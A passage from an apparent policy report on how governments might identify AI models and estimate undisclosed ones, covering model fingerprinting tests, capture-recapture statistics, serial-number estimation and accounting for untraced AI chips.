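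Investigators can compare models without downloading them in full. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a tool that reads 100 to 300 megabytes from fixed positions in a model's file and compares them with samples from 37 base models. The full file is about 15 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters. In a benchmark, the tool identified the right parent for all 13 derivatives and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. Each check takes about two minutes, so checking three million models would take about 11 years on one computer, or six weeks on 100.

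The tool can also estimate how much each source model contributed to some merged models. Monarch-7B's maker published proportions of 36%, 34% and 30%. When given the right candidate models, the tool estimated 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%.

Bin Adil and Aamir wanted a tool whose results anyone could reproduce, partly because of a dispute in July 2025. An anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models typically correlate at 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's, the analysis went offline, and no neutral party could repeat it.

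### Rebuilding a family tree

These tests compare two models at a time, but a government tracing a dangerous model may want to map its whole family, including which copy came from which. Records often don't show this. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) found that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face had no information about their parentage. That is higher than the 44% maximum estimated above for the Qwen family, but it covers every kind of model on the site.

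Horwitz and colleagues rebuild the tree from the weights in three steps:

1. **Distance.** They measure how far apart the weights of each pair of models are. In a test family of 21 models, this distance closely followed the number of steps between two models in the tree.
2. **Direction.** They measure how many unusually large or small weights each model has. The number rises during pre-training and falls during fine-tuning, so a fine-tuned child normally has fewer than its parent.
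3. **Tree.** An algorithm finds the set of parent-child links that connects all the models with the smallest total distance, with a penalty for links that seem to point the wrong way.

The investigator has to know whether each model comes from general training or fine-tuning, because the second step works in opposite directions for the two. A merged model has more than one parent, so it doesn't fit into a tree that gives each model a single parent.

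*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need the models' weights. A child model, like its parent, assigns higher probability to the examples that the parent trained on, so the method measures the probability each model assigns to those examples. The paper's benchmark contains 25 family trees. Investigators could use the method on a private server only if the server returned these probabilities, and many return only text.

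### Identifying a model by its one-word answers

On most servers, an investigator can only ask the model questions. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, shows that very simple questions can be enough. The method uses 96 questions, such as "Name a smell. Reply with one word only." Parikh asked 94 models each question eight times and recorded how often each model gave each answer.

Most of the answers don't help tell models apart, because different models often give the same ones. The questions come from Parikh (2026), *The One-Word Census*, in which 105 models said "oak" 95% of the time when asked for a tree and "serendipity" 46% of the time when asked for any word. Identification depends on the unusual answers, because a model that gives one tends to repeat it.

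To identify an unknown model, Parikh calculates a score for each of the 94 candidates and picks the highest:

score = sum over all answers of log[(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V)]

Here n is how often the candidate gave that answer before, N is how many times it answered the question, and V is the number of different answers across all the models, plus one. The added 0.1 keeps a single new answer from ruling out a candidate.

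Suppose the unknown model's answer to a question about a smell is "petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground. Candidate A gave that answer six times out of eight, and candidate B never did. With 0.1 added to each count, the answer is 6.1/0.1 = 61 times as likely to come from A as from B. Two such answers would be 3,721 times as likely to come from A as from B. If both candidates always answer "oak", that answer doesn't help tell them apart.

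| Questions | Correct model, one answer each | Correct model, two answers each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.1% | 41.5% |
| 10 | 54.5% | 68.0% |
| 20 | 78.2% | 90.7% |
| 40 | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| 96 | 98.4% | 98.7% |

Random guessing would be right 1.1% of the time. For these figures, Parikh held back two of each model's eight answers and built the profiles from the other six. The method was less accurate when the models were given a system prompt, a hidden instruction that comes before the user's message. "You are a helpful assistant" lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 percentage points, and a made-up personality lowered it by 9 to 16.

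Parikh ran a blind test on ten of the models, questioning them under random code names through another hosting company, DeepInfra, and recording the guesses before looking at the key. All ten guesses were right with the full set of questions, and eight were right with only the best 20 questions. Ten models is a small sample, so the true accuracy with the full set could be as low as 69%. The test may also have been slightly too easy, because some of the answers in the profiles could have come from DeepInfra.

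Parikh then spent $7.20 auditing 96 commercial services that each claimed to run one of 13 open-weight models. The answers matched the claimed model for 92 of them. One service that advertised Llama 4 Maverick was almost certainly running Google's Gemma 4. It identified itself as Gemma 4 in two of three replies and charged for exactly as many tokens as Gemma 4 would have used. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release, but the service had disappeared from the marketplace by 20 October. Another mismatch probably came from a change in settings, and two remain unexplained.

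A government could use the same method to find out which known model a server is running. It would work much less well for an undisclosed or secretly trained model, because the method always picks one of the 94 models it has profiles for. Parikh has not tested a way to reject all 94, so the method would identify a completely new model as whichever of them it most resembles. An owner who knows the questions could also train a model to give misleading answers.

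### Testing for kinship

Recognising a known model is easier than showing that an unfamiliar one descends from it. When Parikh pooled models from the same family in the census, they shared more rare answers than expected, but no single pair stood out. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) assigned each of 163 models to the family of the model with the most similar answers. The assignments were right 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance.

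Other researchers have designed tests specifically for whether one model was derived from another. They usually report recall, the share of real matches that the test detects, and precision, the share of reported matches that are real. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that gives a suspect model and its supposed base model the same short random texts and counts how often they predict the same next token. It compares the suspect with unrelated control models in the same way, and reports a match only if the suspect agrees with its supposed base model significantly more often than with every control.

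The test reached 90 to 95% precision and 80 to 90% recall on more than 600 models, all with at most about 4 billion parameters. On the larger of the two benchmarks, querying the models with 2,000 texts instead of 500 raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%, because the test began to pick up resemblances between unrelated models. The controls matter even more than the number of texts, since precision on that benchmark fell below 10% with only four controls chosen at random. Two medical models, for example, may agree often just because both are about medicine, and only another medical model among the controls would reveal this.

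In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) look for mistakes that a model shares with its base model. They choose 40 multiple-choice questions to which the base model consistently gives the same wrong answer and an unrelated model usually doesn't. A model derived from the base model tends to repeat these mistakes. They ask every question with the options in four different orders to make sure that a model isn't just choosing the first option each time.

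Among 770 pairs of models, Stemma found 87.8% of the related pairs with a false alarm rate of 1%. At the same rate, the test by Nikolić and colleagues found only 19.4%. Much of the gap comes from the format of the questions. Zhang and colleagues used plain text for the base models but a chat format for most of the derivatives, which made the older methods less accurate. When all the questions were in plain text, Stemma found 89.8% and the best older method found 81.6%. An investigator questioning a stranger's server can't always choose the format, so the first comparison is probably more realistic.

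### Why a 1% false alarm rate is too high

A test with a 1% false alarm rate produces tens of thousands of wrong matches when officials check millions of models. Suppose they want to find every derivative of one dangerous base model among the roughly three million models on Hugging Face, and 3,000 of those models are derivatives. A test with Stemma's detection rate would find 2,634 of them.

| False alarm rate | Real matches | Wrong matches | Share of matches that are real |
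|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,634 | 29,970 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 2,634 | 2,997 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 2,634 | 300 | 90% |
| 0.0001% | 2,634 | 3 | 99.9% |

At 1%, eleven of every twelve matches would be wrong. The lower rows are also too optimistic, because a stricter test would miss more of the real derivatives.

Nobody has shown that an answer-based test can reach the lower false-alarm rates. Stemma's benchmark has 672 unrelated pairs, too few to measure a rate much below one in 670. Some weight-based tools have the same problem. A tool with no false alarms in 107 comparisons could still have a true rate of up to about 2.8%, which would mean some 84,000 wrong matches among three million models. Thakur and Khoury's score separated related from unrelated Llama models by a huge margin, but with only seven unrelated models for comparison, the formal guarantee is just that the chance of a false alarm is at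 most one in eight.

The exact p-values from Zhu and colleagues are much better suited to this scale. To keep the chance of any wrong match among three million tests below 5%, officials would need a p-value below 0.05 divided by three million, or about 1.7 × 10^-8. The related pairs in the study had p-values far below that. Comparing all three million models with each other would take about 4.5 trillion tests. Even a one-in-a-million false alarm rate would then produce 4.5 million wrong matches, but the related pairs in the study would still pass the stricter threshold needed for that many tests.

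Officials can therefore compare the weights of models on Hugging Face from the start, or use the weights to check matches from a test that needs less computation. modelDNA would need about 45 days on one computer to check the 32,604 matches in the first row of the table. For a model on a private server, officials have only its answers. A match based on those answers is a reason to ask the owner for the weights, but Zhang and colleagues warn against relying on Stemma alone to accuse anyone.

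### When a model has learned from another's answers

A distilled student model may pick up its teacher's habits, including the rare answers and mistakes that answer-based tests look for, even if it starts from fresh random weights. When Thakur and Khoury compared the weights of small distilled models with those of their teachers, the similarity scores averaged 0.002, no higher than for unrelated models. The lowest score for a real derivative was 0.855.

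Models can also give similar answers without distillation, because developers train on similar web text, and a growing share of that text comes from other models. In a comparison by Zhu and colleagues, CodeLlama's predictions differed more from those of Llama 2, the model it was built from, than two independently trained models' predictions differed from each other. An investigator who compared only answers could have misidentified which models were related.

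The accusation that Moonshot distilled Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable is hard to settle. Comparing weights can't detect distillation, so the evidence would have to come from the models' answers. Parikh's census included both K3 and Fable 5, and no pair of models in it shared enough rare answers to stand out. That is only weak evidence that K3 wasn't distilled from Fable, because Parikh asked each question just eight times, and distilling coding skills might not pass on a preference for certain trees or smells.

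Many models take their weights from one model and learn behaviour from another. For example, mistral7b-distilled-from-deepseek-r1-qwen32b, in Stemma's benchmark, is a Mistral model that somebody trained further on answers from a DeepSeek model. Its weights make it a derivative of Mistral. A model trained from scratch on another model's answers comes from a separate training run, and an official who mistook it for a derivative of that other model would count one trained model too few.

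## Can statistics estimate the models that no list contains?

Every search for AI models misses some. When two searches cover the same ground, researchers can use the overlap between their results to estimate how many models both missed. This method is called capture-recapture, or multiple systems estimation when it uses several lists. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Binette and Steorts, 2021) reports that John Graunt used similar reasoning to estimate London's population in 1661. Researchers have since used the method to estimate numbers of fish, software faults and war deaths.

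### Two lists and their overlap

*Modern Slavery* (Silverman, 2014) explains the idea with the example of fish in a pond. Someone catches 100 fish, marks them and puts them back. A later catch of 100 includes 20 marked fish. Since a fifth of the second catch is marked, the 100 marked fish are probably about a fifth of all the fish in the pond, which would put the total at about 500.

For lists, let n1 and n2 be the number of entries on each, m the number on both, and N the unknown total. If being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on the other, the first list should contain about the same share of the second list as of the whole population:

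m / n2 = n1 / N, so N = n1 × n2 / m

Suppose a public database contains 40 powerful models, a government register contains 35, and 28 are in both. The database has 28 of the register's 35 models, or 80%, so it probably has about 80% of all powerful models. The estimated total is 40 × 35 / 28 = 50. The two lists together contain 40 + 35 − 28 = 47 different models, which leaves an estimated three that are on neither list.

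The formula tends to give too high a total when the overlap is small, and it gives no answer at all when there is no overlap. Chapman's correction reduces the first problem and avoids the second:

N = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Here it gives 41 × 36 / 29 − 1 = 49.9, almost the same as before. The standard error is about 2.2, so the 95% range runs from 47, the number of models already known, to about 54. If two lists of ten models have only one model in common, the simple formula gives 100 and Chapman's gives 59.5.

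### Models kept off both lists

If developers had deliberately kept 20 more models off both lists, the true total would be 70. The database would still have 40 models, the register 35 and the overlap 28, so the estimate would stay at 50, with the same narrow range, as it would if developers had hidden 2,000 models.

Capture-recapture can estimate the number of only those models that had some chance of appearing on each list. Every version of the method assumes something about how unlisted cases relate to listed ones, and Binette and Steorts quote earlier work stating that this relation "can neither be learned from data nor tested". An undisclosed model has no chance of entering a database of announced models, and a secretly trained one has little chance of entering any list. The method is better suited to unreported public models and openly shared derivatives.

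### Why AI models break the assumptions

Even for public models, the two-list formula depends on four assumptions, and each can fail.

The formula assumes a **closed population**, meaning that the same models exist when both lists are made. Suppose 50 servers are online in January, and by December ten have gone and ten new ones have replaced them. A January scan finds 40 and a December scan finds 25. If each scan finds servers at random, 16 will appear in both on average, and the formula then gives 62.5, although only 50 were online at either time. In *Modern Slavery Research*, Silverman describes the same problem with internet addresses in reports of online child sexual abuse, because addresses drop in and out of use. He and Rowland Seymour are combining multiple lists with a model of these changes. Scans for AI servers would need a similar correction.

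Officials have to recognise when the same model appears on both lists. If they miss seven of the 28 matches because the register uses different names, the estimate rises from 50 to 67. False matches lower the estimate. Matching is difficult for AI models because one entry may cover a whole family, while another covers a single version.

This method assumes that the lists are independent, but officials will naturally use public databases to find developers who have not reported. If they added to the register all 12 models that only the database contained, the register would grow to 47 and the overlap to 40. The estimate would then be 40 × 47 / 40 = 47, which implies that no models are missing. A list of open-weight models and a list of mostly closed models would have the opposite problem, because they would share few entries and the estimate would be too high.

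**The formula assumes that every model has an equal chance of being listed.** In practice, the leading companies' models are well known and tend to appear on every list, while obscure models appear on few or none. Suppose there are 100 models and two lists. Thirty models are famous and have a 90% chance of being on each list, and the other 70 have a 10% chance. Each list will contain about 34 models, and about 25 will be on both. The formula gives 34 × 34 / 25 = 46. Officials would know of 43 models and conclude that they were missing three, but they would actually be missing 57.

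Binette and Steorts prove that when the same individuals are easy to find on both of two lists, such differences between individuals make the estimate too low. In one of their examples, the two lists together contain 20% of the population, and the estimate is five-ninths of the true total. This is probably the most serious error for public AI models, because famous models are more likely to appear on almost every list.

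### Adding a third list

With a third list, officials can measure how closely the other two are related. Suppose they also have a leaderboard of test results for 32 models.

| | On the leaderboard | Not on the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| In the database and the register | 20 | 8 |
| In the database only | 6 | 6 |
| In the register only | 3 | 4 |
| In neither | 3 | unknown |

All four counts are known for the models on the leaderboard. Multiplying the number of models in both the database and the register by the number in neither, then dividing by each of the two single-list counts, gives (20 × 3) / (6 × 3) = 3.3. If the two lists were independent, the result would be about 1, so they overlap more than chance would explain.

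The usual next step is to assume that the database and register are related in the same way among models not on the leaderboard. The number of models on no list, x, must then satisfy (8 × x) / (6 × 4) = 3.3, so x is 10. Adding the 50 known models gives a total of 60, ten more than the two-list estimate. But the result is sensitive to small changes, and one more model found only on the leaderboard would raise the total to about 64.

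With more lists, statisticians fit statistical models that allow for links between several pairs of lists, but they still have to assume something about the number of AI models on no list. Adding lists beyond the third may also do little to correct the error that arises because famous models are more likely to be listed. In Binette and Steorts' calculations, a third list greatly reduced the error from unequal chances of being listed, but a fourth, fifth or sixth hardly helped. Even fairly modest differences between individuals' chances could leave the estimate at half the true total. With three or more lists, the estimate can also be either too high or too low.

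The statistician Anne Chao developed a more cautious approach, which gives a lower bound instead of a best guess. It uses f1, the number of models on exactly one list, and f2, the number on exactly two. If many models are on only one list, there are probably others on none. For t lists:

unseen models ≥ ((t − 1) / t) × f1² / (2 × f2)

In the example, 13 models are on one list and 17 are on two, so the bound is (2/3) × 169 / 34 = 3.3 unseen models, or at least 53 in total. The bound allows some models to be much easier to find than others, but it requires that, for any given model, the lists are independent and about equally likely to include it. A matching error can make the bound too high. If officials fail to match one model that is on two lists, they count it as two models on one list each, and the bound rises from 3.3 to 4.7.

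Chao's bound is easier to defend than a single total because hidden models do not make it wrong. If developers kept another 20 models off every list, "at least 53" would still be true, though much less informative.

### The estimate of modern slavery in Britain

British authorities recorded 2,744 potential victims of modern slavery in 2013. To estimate how many they had missed, Bernard Silverman, then chief scientific adviser to the Home Office, sorted the cases into five lists by source: local authorities, charities, police, other government bodies and the general public. Only 221 people, or 8%, were on more than one list.

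Silverman's model included links between six of the ten possible pairs of lists. For example, people known to a local authority were more likely to also be known to the police. The model estimated a total of 11,313 victims, with a 95% range of 9,918 to 13,046. The government rounded this range to 10,000–13,000. If that range is right, the authorities knew of about 20 to 30% of victims. Silverman called the findings tentative, but they contributed to the debates that led to the Modern Slavery Act 2015.

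Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019), in *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, argued that Silverman's range was far too narrow. He had used the data to choose which links to include, then calculated the range as if that choice were certain. The critics tested his procedure on 10,000 artificial datasets in which they knew the number of unseen victims. The 95% ranges contained the true number only 39.1% of the time. When they included all ten links in the real data, the range widened to between 6,155 and 20,761. Another standard way of choosing links, which also considered links among three lists, gave a total of 5,552 and a range that ended at 7,485, well below the bottom of Silverman's.

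*Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Vincent, Bales and colleagues, 2020) defended the method. According to the critics' reply, *Whitehead et al. Response to “Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation”* (Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues, 2020), it suggested that they should have tested the method on data in which the four links Silverman left out really were absent. The critics answered that a method should work whatever the truth is. They acknowledged that a newer calculation, which allows for uncertainty about the links, looked more promising. It gave a range of 9,300 to 14,300, about 1.6 times as wide as the original range. But it still assumed that there were no links among three lists, and the critics thought the data were too sparse to check that assumption.

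Silverman himself reported in *Model fitting in Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* (2019) that two other accepted methods gave central estimates of about 22,000 to 23,000. The high figures disappeared when he removed reports from the general public, which often lacked the detail needed to match them with other records. So one badly matched list could double the estimate. His own new method gave 11,000 to 14,000. Binette and Steorts later found that a very slight change to one setting in another method raised the top of the estimated range from 15,000 to 30,000.

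In March 2020 the UK's Office for National Statistics recommended against repeating the 2014 method, and its *Modern slavery in the UK* (2020) said no suitable method was available. The Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's *Modern Slavery Prevalence Estimation in the UK* (2025) disagreed, calling multiple systems estimation the least biased and most cost-efficient option. Its verdict is not entirely independent, because the review came from the University of Nottingham's Rights Lab, where Silverman worked when he published his 2019 analysis.

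Researchers can test the method on cases where the answer is known. Binette and Steorts took the 94 people on the local authority list, 40 of whom also appeared on other lists. They used the overlaps among those other lists to estimate the total, then compared the estimate with 94. Across similar tests on British, Dutch and Australian data, the best method's 95% ranges contained the true total about 90% of the time. A government could run a similar test by using other lists to estimate how many AI models are on its own register, then comparing the estimate with the actual count. A good result would be encouraging, but it would not show whether the method works for models that are on no list.

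Whitehead and colleagues would rather governments track the number of known victims, which doesn't depend on a statistical model. For AI, officials could publish how many powerful models they found outside the register each year and how hard they looked. A rise might reflect more models or better searching, but readers could at least see how the searching had changed.

### Tanks, chips and serial numbers

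In the Second World War, the Allies estimated German tank production from serial numbers on tanks they had captured or destroyed. If a manufacturer numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on, the highest number in a random sample is a minimum for the total. The true total is probably a little higher, and the gaps between the observed numbers indicate by how much. With k tanks and a highest number of M, the average gap is M/k − 1, so the estimate is

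N = M + M/k − 1

Scientific American's *How math helped the Allies win World War II* works through a sample of 15 tanks whose highest serial number is 242. The average gap between serial numbers is about 15, and adding that to 242 gives an estimate of 257 tanks in total.

After the war, *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) compared the estimates of monthly production with German records.

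| Month | Serial numbers | Conventional intelligence | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 |

The serial-number estimate was 39% too high in June 1940 but within 10% of the true figure in the other two months. The conventional estimates were four and a half to eight times the true figure.

Applying the formula was easier than preparing the data. According to the blog post *Economic Intelligence*, analysts had to decode the numbering formats and work out which company had made each product. The method failed badly when the United States tried it on Soviet bombers, according to Cook, who writes a blog on applied mathematics. In 1958 American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have 700 long-range bombers soon. A manufacturer that knows outsiders are reading its serial numbers can also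 skip some to appear more productive.

Serial numbers could help inspectors estimate how many AI chips have been made, because each chip is a separate object and its maker can give it a unique number. If the numbers run in order, inspectors could estimate total production from a random sample of chips. *The German Tank Problem with Multiple Factories* (2024) extends the formula for this estimate to products from several factories, which may each have their own sequence. But seized or resold chips are not a random sample, and inspectors who know total production still don't know where the chips are or what they are training.

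Models have no equivalent of serial numbers. Copying a model's weights produces an identical file with no new number, so a thousand running copies look the same as one. You can't count training runs from version names either. OpenAI, for example, went from o1 to o3 without releasing an o2.

### Which lists could a government combine?

Nobody appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate of the number of AI models. The closest work, *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025), uses related statistical methods to estimate how much knowledge language models contain, including how many theorems. Governments could try capture-recapture on lists they already have, at least for the more visible models.

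| Population | Lists to combine | What to match | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public models above a compute threshold | Epoch AI's database, EU notifications, leaderboards | Developer, version, training run | Too low, because famous models are on every list |
| Derivatives | Hugging Face, ModelScope, server scans | Weights or model fingerprint | Either direction: joint uploads lower it, missed matches raise it |
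| Undisclosed models | Evaluators' records, company risk reports, tips from employees | Internal name, training run | Unknown, because there are few entries and many lack names |
| Models trained in secret | None | Nothing to match | No estimate possible |

Outsiders don't know how many of the 33 models above 10^25 FLOP on Epoch AI's list are also in the European Commission's files. The Commission could make it possible to estimate the number of public models, without naming any, by publishing its total and the number of models on both lists. If its total were 30 and 22 models were on both lists, the estimate would be 33 × 30 / 22 = 45. Both lists would first have to cover the same period and the same market. Epoch's list is worldwide and stops in mid-2025, while developers notify the Commission only of models that fall under EU law.

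A government that wanted better estimates would need to plan its record-keeping in advance. The Home Office currently merges several referrals of the same person into one record, which destroys the overlap that the method needs. The 2025 review recommends ending this practice. An AI register should keep every report of a model separately, with its source and date. It should also note when one source learned of the model from another, so that analysts can allow for dependence between lists.

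Officials would also need a common rule for what counts as one model. If they counted training runs, they could combine an announcement, a notification and an employee's tip about the same system, even if each used a different name. Much of this information is secret, but the statistician doesn't need to see it. In some slavery studies, a trusted person matched the records, and analysts working on data from New Orleans received only a table of counts, with the agencies labelled A to H.

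### Asking experts when there are no lists

Governments may have to rely on structured expert judgement to estimate the number of undisclosed and secretly trained models. Experts make their estimates separately before discussing them, so that the most senior person doesn't sway the others. Each gives a range as well as a best guess. The question must be precise, such as "How many models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP were in use inside US companies on 1 December 2026 but unannounced?"

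Some versions of the method also test the experts with questions whose answers the organisers know but the experts don't. If an expert gives 90% ranges for 20 such questions, about 18 of the ranges should contain the right answer. An expert with only eight that do is overconfident, and the organisers give that expert's estimates less weight. Anthropic's training compute would have made a good test question before Kaplan disclosed that outside estimates were typically too high.

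Suppose three experts put the chance that companies hold more than 20 undisclosed models at 10%, 30% and 80%. Their plain average is 40%. If the first expert did best on the test questions and the organisers weight the three experts' answers at 60%, 30% and 10%, the combined chance falls to 23%. But the third expert might be the only one who has worked inside a frontier company. The test questions can't show who has seen the hidden models, because they measure how well people judge uncertainty in general.

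Agreement among experts can also mislead, for much the same reason as overlap between dependent lists. If ten experts have all read the same leaked document, their similar answers are little better than one. An expert who is certain that no secret training exists will not change their mind, whatever the evidence. Whitehead and colleagues similarly criticise statistical methods that start from prior opinions, because policymakers who didn't share those opinions have no reason to accept the result. Organisers should therefore publish the individual answers and reasons alongside the combined figure, without names if necessary.

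Experts are probably more useful for estimating the parts of a calculation than the total. For example, the range of 7 to 40 undisclosed models at frontier companies depends on guesses about how long companies hold models before announcing them and how many they never plan to release. Former employees and outside evaluators could give better-informed ranges for both, and officials could correct those ranges as companies disclosed more dates.

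## How much secret training could untraced chips support?

A secretly trained model may not appear on any list, but large training runs require chips that only a few companies make. In a method called chip accounting, investigators estimate how many of these chips exist, subtract the ones with known owners, and treat the rest as the most an unknown developer could have.

### Subtracting the known owners

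Epoch AI publishes the most detailed public estimate of who owns AI chips. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch calculates the number of chips sold from chip makers' revenue and average prices, then divides those chips among owners. Nvidia has told investors that its five largest customers bring in slightly over half of its data-centre revenue, and analysts estimate how much each of them buys. For xAI, Epoch used the capacity of the company's two largest data centres, and for the cloud company CoreWeave, it used stock-market filings.

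Koopmanschap and Barten built on these data in July 2026. They call the units chips, but the figures match Epoch's totals in H100-equivalents.

| Owner | Millions of H100-equivalents, end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 14.3 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 |
| xAI | 0.55 |
| **Traced to named companies** | **15.7** |
| Chinese companies, bought officially or made in China | 1.12 |
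| Everyone else | 3.36 |
| **Total** | **20.2** |

The first row follows from the 71% share that Epoch AI gives for the five companies.

Most of the chips in the "everyone else" row are probably not hidden. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the row includes dozens of smaller cloud companies, projects backed by non-US governments, and scientific laboratories. Tesla alone has reported 120,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect investigators could trace much of the 4.5 million outside the named companies, which would leave "on the order of a million" untraced. They show no calculation for this figure, and elsewhere they say hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

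Epoch's ownership data stop at the end of 2025, and the stock has grown a lot since. The computing power sold each quarter is multiplying by about 2.5 each year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and Google's chip supplier Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. If the total stock grows at the same rate, it will reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. The same untraced share, about 5%, would be 2.5 million. The calculations below use one million because it is the published figure.

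### Missing chips and missing plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps similar accounts for plutonium and enriched uranium. At each plant, inspectors check the operator's records against what is physically there:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The result is rarely zero, because some material sticks to pipes and every measurement is slightly off. Inspectors worry when the gap is larger than these errors can explain. But at a big plant, the errors themselves can be large. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, its accounts could be off by 80 kg, ten times the amount the IAEA assumes could be enough for a bomb.

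Chip accounting has the same problem on a larger scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's own TPU chips at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a range from 3.1 to 4.5 million. That range spans 1.4 million, more than the million that are supposedly missing. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) also reports that in April 2026 Epoch discovered it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips, which had added about a million H100-equivalents to the "other" category. Koopmanschap and Barten don't say whether they used the corrected data. If they didn't, correcting the error would reduce "everyone else" from 3.36 million to about 2.4 million.

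Nobody takes a physical inventory of the world's chips, so the million comes from subtracting one estimate from another. The closest thing to a nuclear-style check was at Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites, according to reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Some or all of the roughly 50,000 missing chips may have gone to China, but Epoch's model includes the possibility that none did.

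An inspector can count chips exactly, which makes them easier to account for than plutonium in that respect. But even a perfect count would miss a secret model that a company could train on chips that never leave their declared building. Someone who wants to build a bomb from a civilian plant's plutonium, by contrast, has to take it out of the plant.

### From chips to training runs

At 16-bit precision, an H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second. With 40% utilisation, a million of them would do

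1,000,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^20 operations a second

A run of 10^26 FLOP would take 250,000 seconds, or 2.9 days.

| Size of each run | Time using all the chips | Most runs in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 7 hours | 1,260 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2.9 days | 126 |
| 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP (Epoch's estimate for Grok-3) | 13 days | 27 |

These maximums could be twice as high if a developer trained entirely at 8-bit precision. Epoch AI defines an H100-equivalent by the chip's 8-bit speed, which is 1.979 × 10^15 operations a second (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). At that speed and the same utilisation, the developer could finish about 250 runs of 10^26 FLOP a year.

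In practice the number of runs would be far lower. OpenAI had an estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to the same documentation, and nobody thinks it was training hundreds of frontier models a year. Developers also need chips for experiments and for running finished models. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. A secret developer with few users could use a larger share of its compute for training, but would still need some for experiments.

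The limit also depends on how many people own the untraced chips. If a hundred owners had 10,000 H100s each, each could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 289 days. If a thousand owners had 1,000 each, that run would take each of them nearly eight years unless they linked their clusters, though each could still finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in 289 days. The same million chips could therefore support 126 hidden models above 10^26 FLOP in a year or none, and governments can't determine from chip accounting which figure is closer.

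### How many chips have smugglers taken to China?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Smuggled chips are the best-studied part of the untraced stock. Epoch assumes they did not come from Nvidia's largest customers, so most should be in the "everyone else" row.

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first starts with known cases from 2024 and 2025 in which chips allegedly left legitimate supply chains. These add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly nine-tenths of that comes from the Megaspeed case and one in which US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of equipment. Epoch then adjusted for false or exaggerated allegations and for undetected smuggling.

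The detection rate matters most. Suppose half of the 282,000 reached China. The total is then 564,000 if investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, 176,000 if they detect 80%, and 1.4 million if they detect 10%. Epoch used a median of about 25%, partly because investigators detect about a quarter of tax evasion. Its full model gives 530,000, with a 90% range from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The second method starts with the black market inside China. Epoch multiplied the number of sellers by the chips each sells in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. Journalists had found 70 to 100 sellers, but their sales vary widely, and the model uses a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips a year for a typical seller. This gives an estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

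Epoch averaged the two estimates to get its final figure of 660,000. The combined range is narrower than either original range, which Epoch acknowledges is partly due to the averaging. The two methods also share some evidence. The *Financial Times* reported black-market sales of more than $1 billion in mid-2025, and some of those chips may be the ones that prosecutors say left Supermicro. Nobody can match the two sets of chips, so the overlap can't be used for a capture-recapture estimate either.

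| Estimate | Period | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| Zakaria | through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | through 2025 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, gave a median of about 140,000 chips, which Epoch converted for comparison. The estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch borrowed much of its black-market model from CNAS.

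At Epoch's median estimate, the smuggled chips could do 83 training runs of 10^26 FLOP each per year. But a company that hides where it got its chips may still publish what it trains on them.

### The accusation against Moonshot

Kimi K3 may be an example. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused its developer, Moonshot, of illegally acquiring Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most powerful. The Straits Times says it is unclear how many the government thinks the company has.

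Moonshot also uses about 20,000 Nvidia chips through an agreement with Alibaba, according to The Straits Times, citing Bloomberg. The chips could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 145 days if they are H100s, or in 57 days if they are Blackwells, which count as about 2.5 H100s each. Epoch counts rented chips under the company that owns them, so even a complete list of owners would not connect these to Moonshot.

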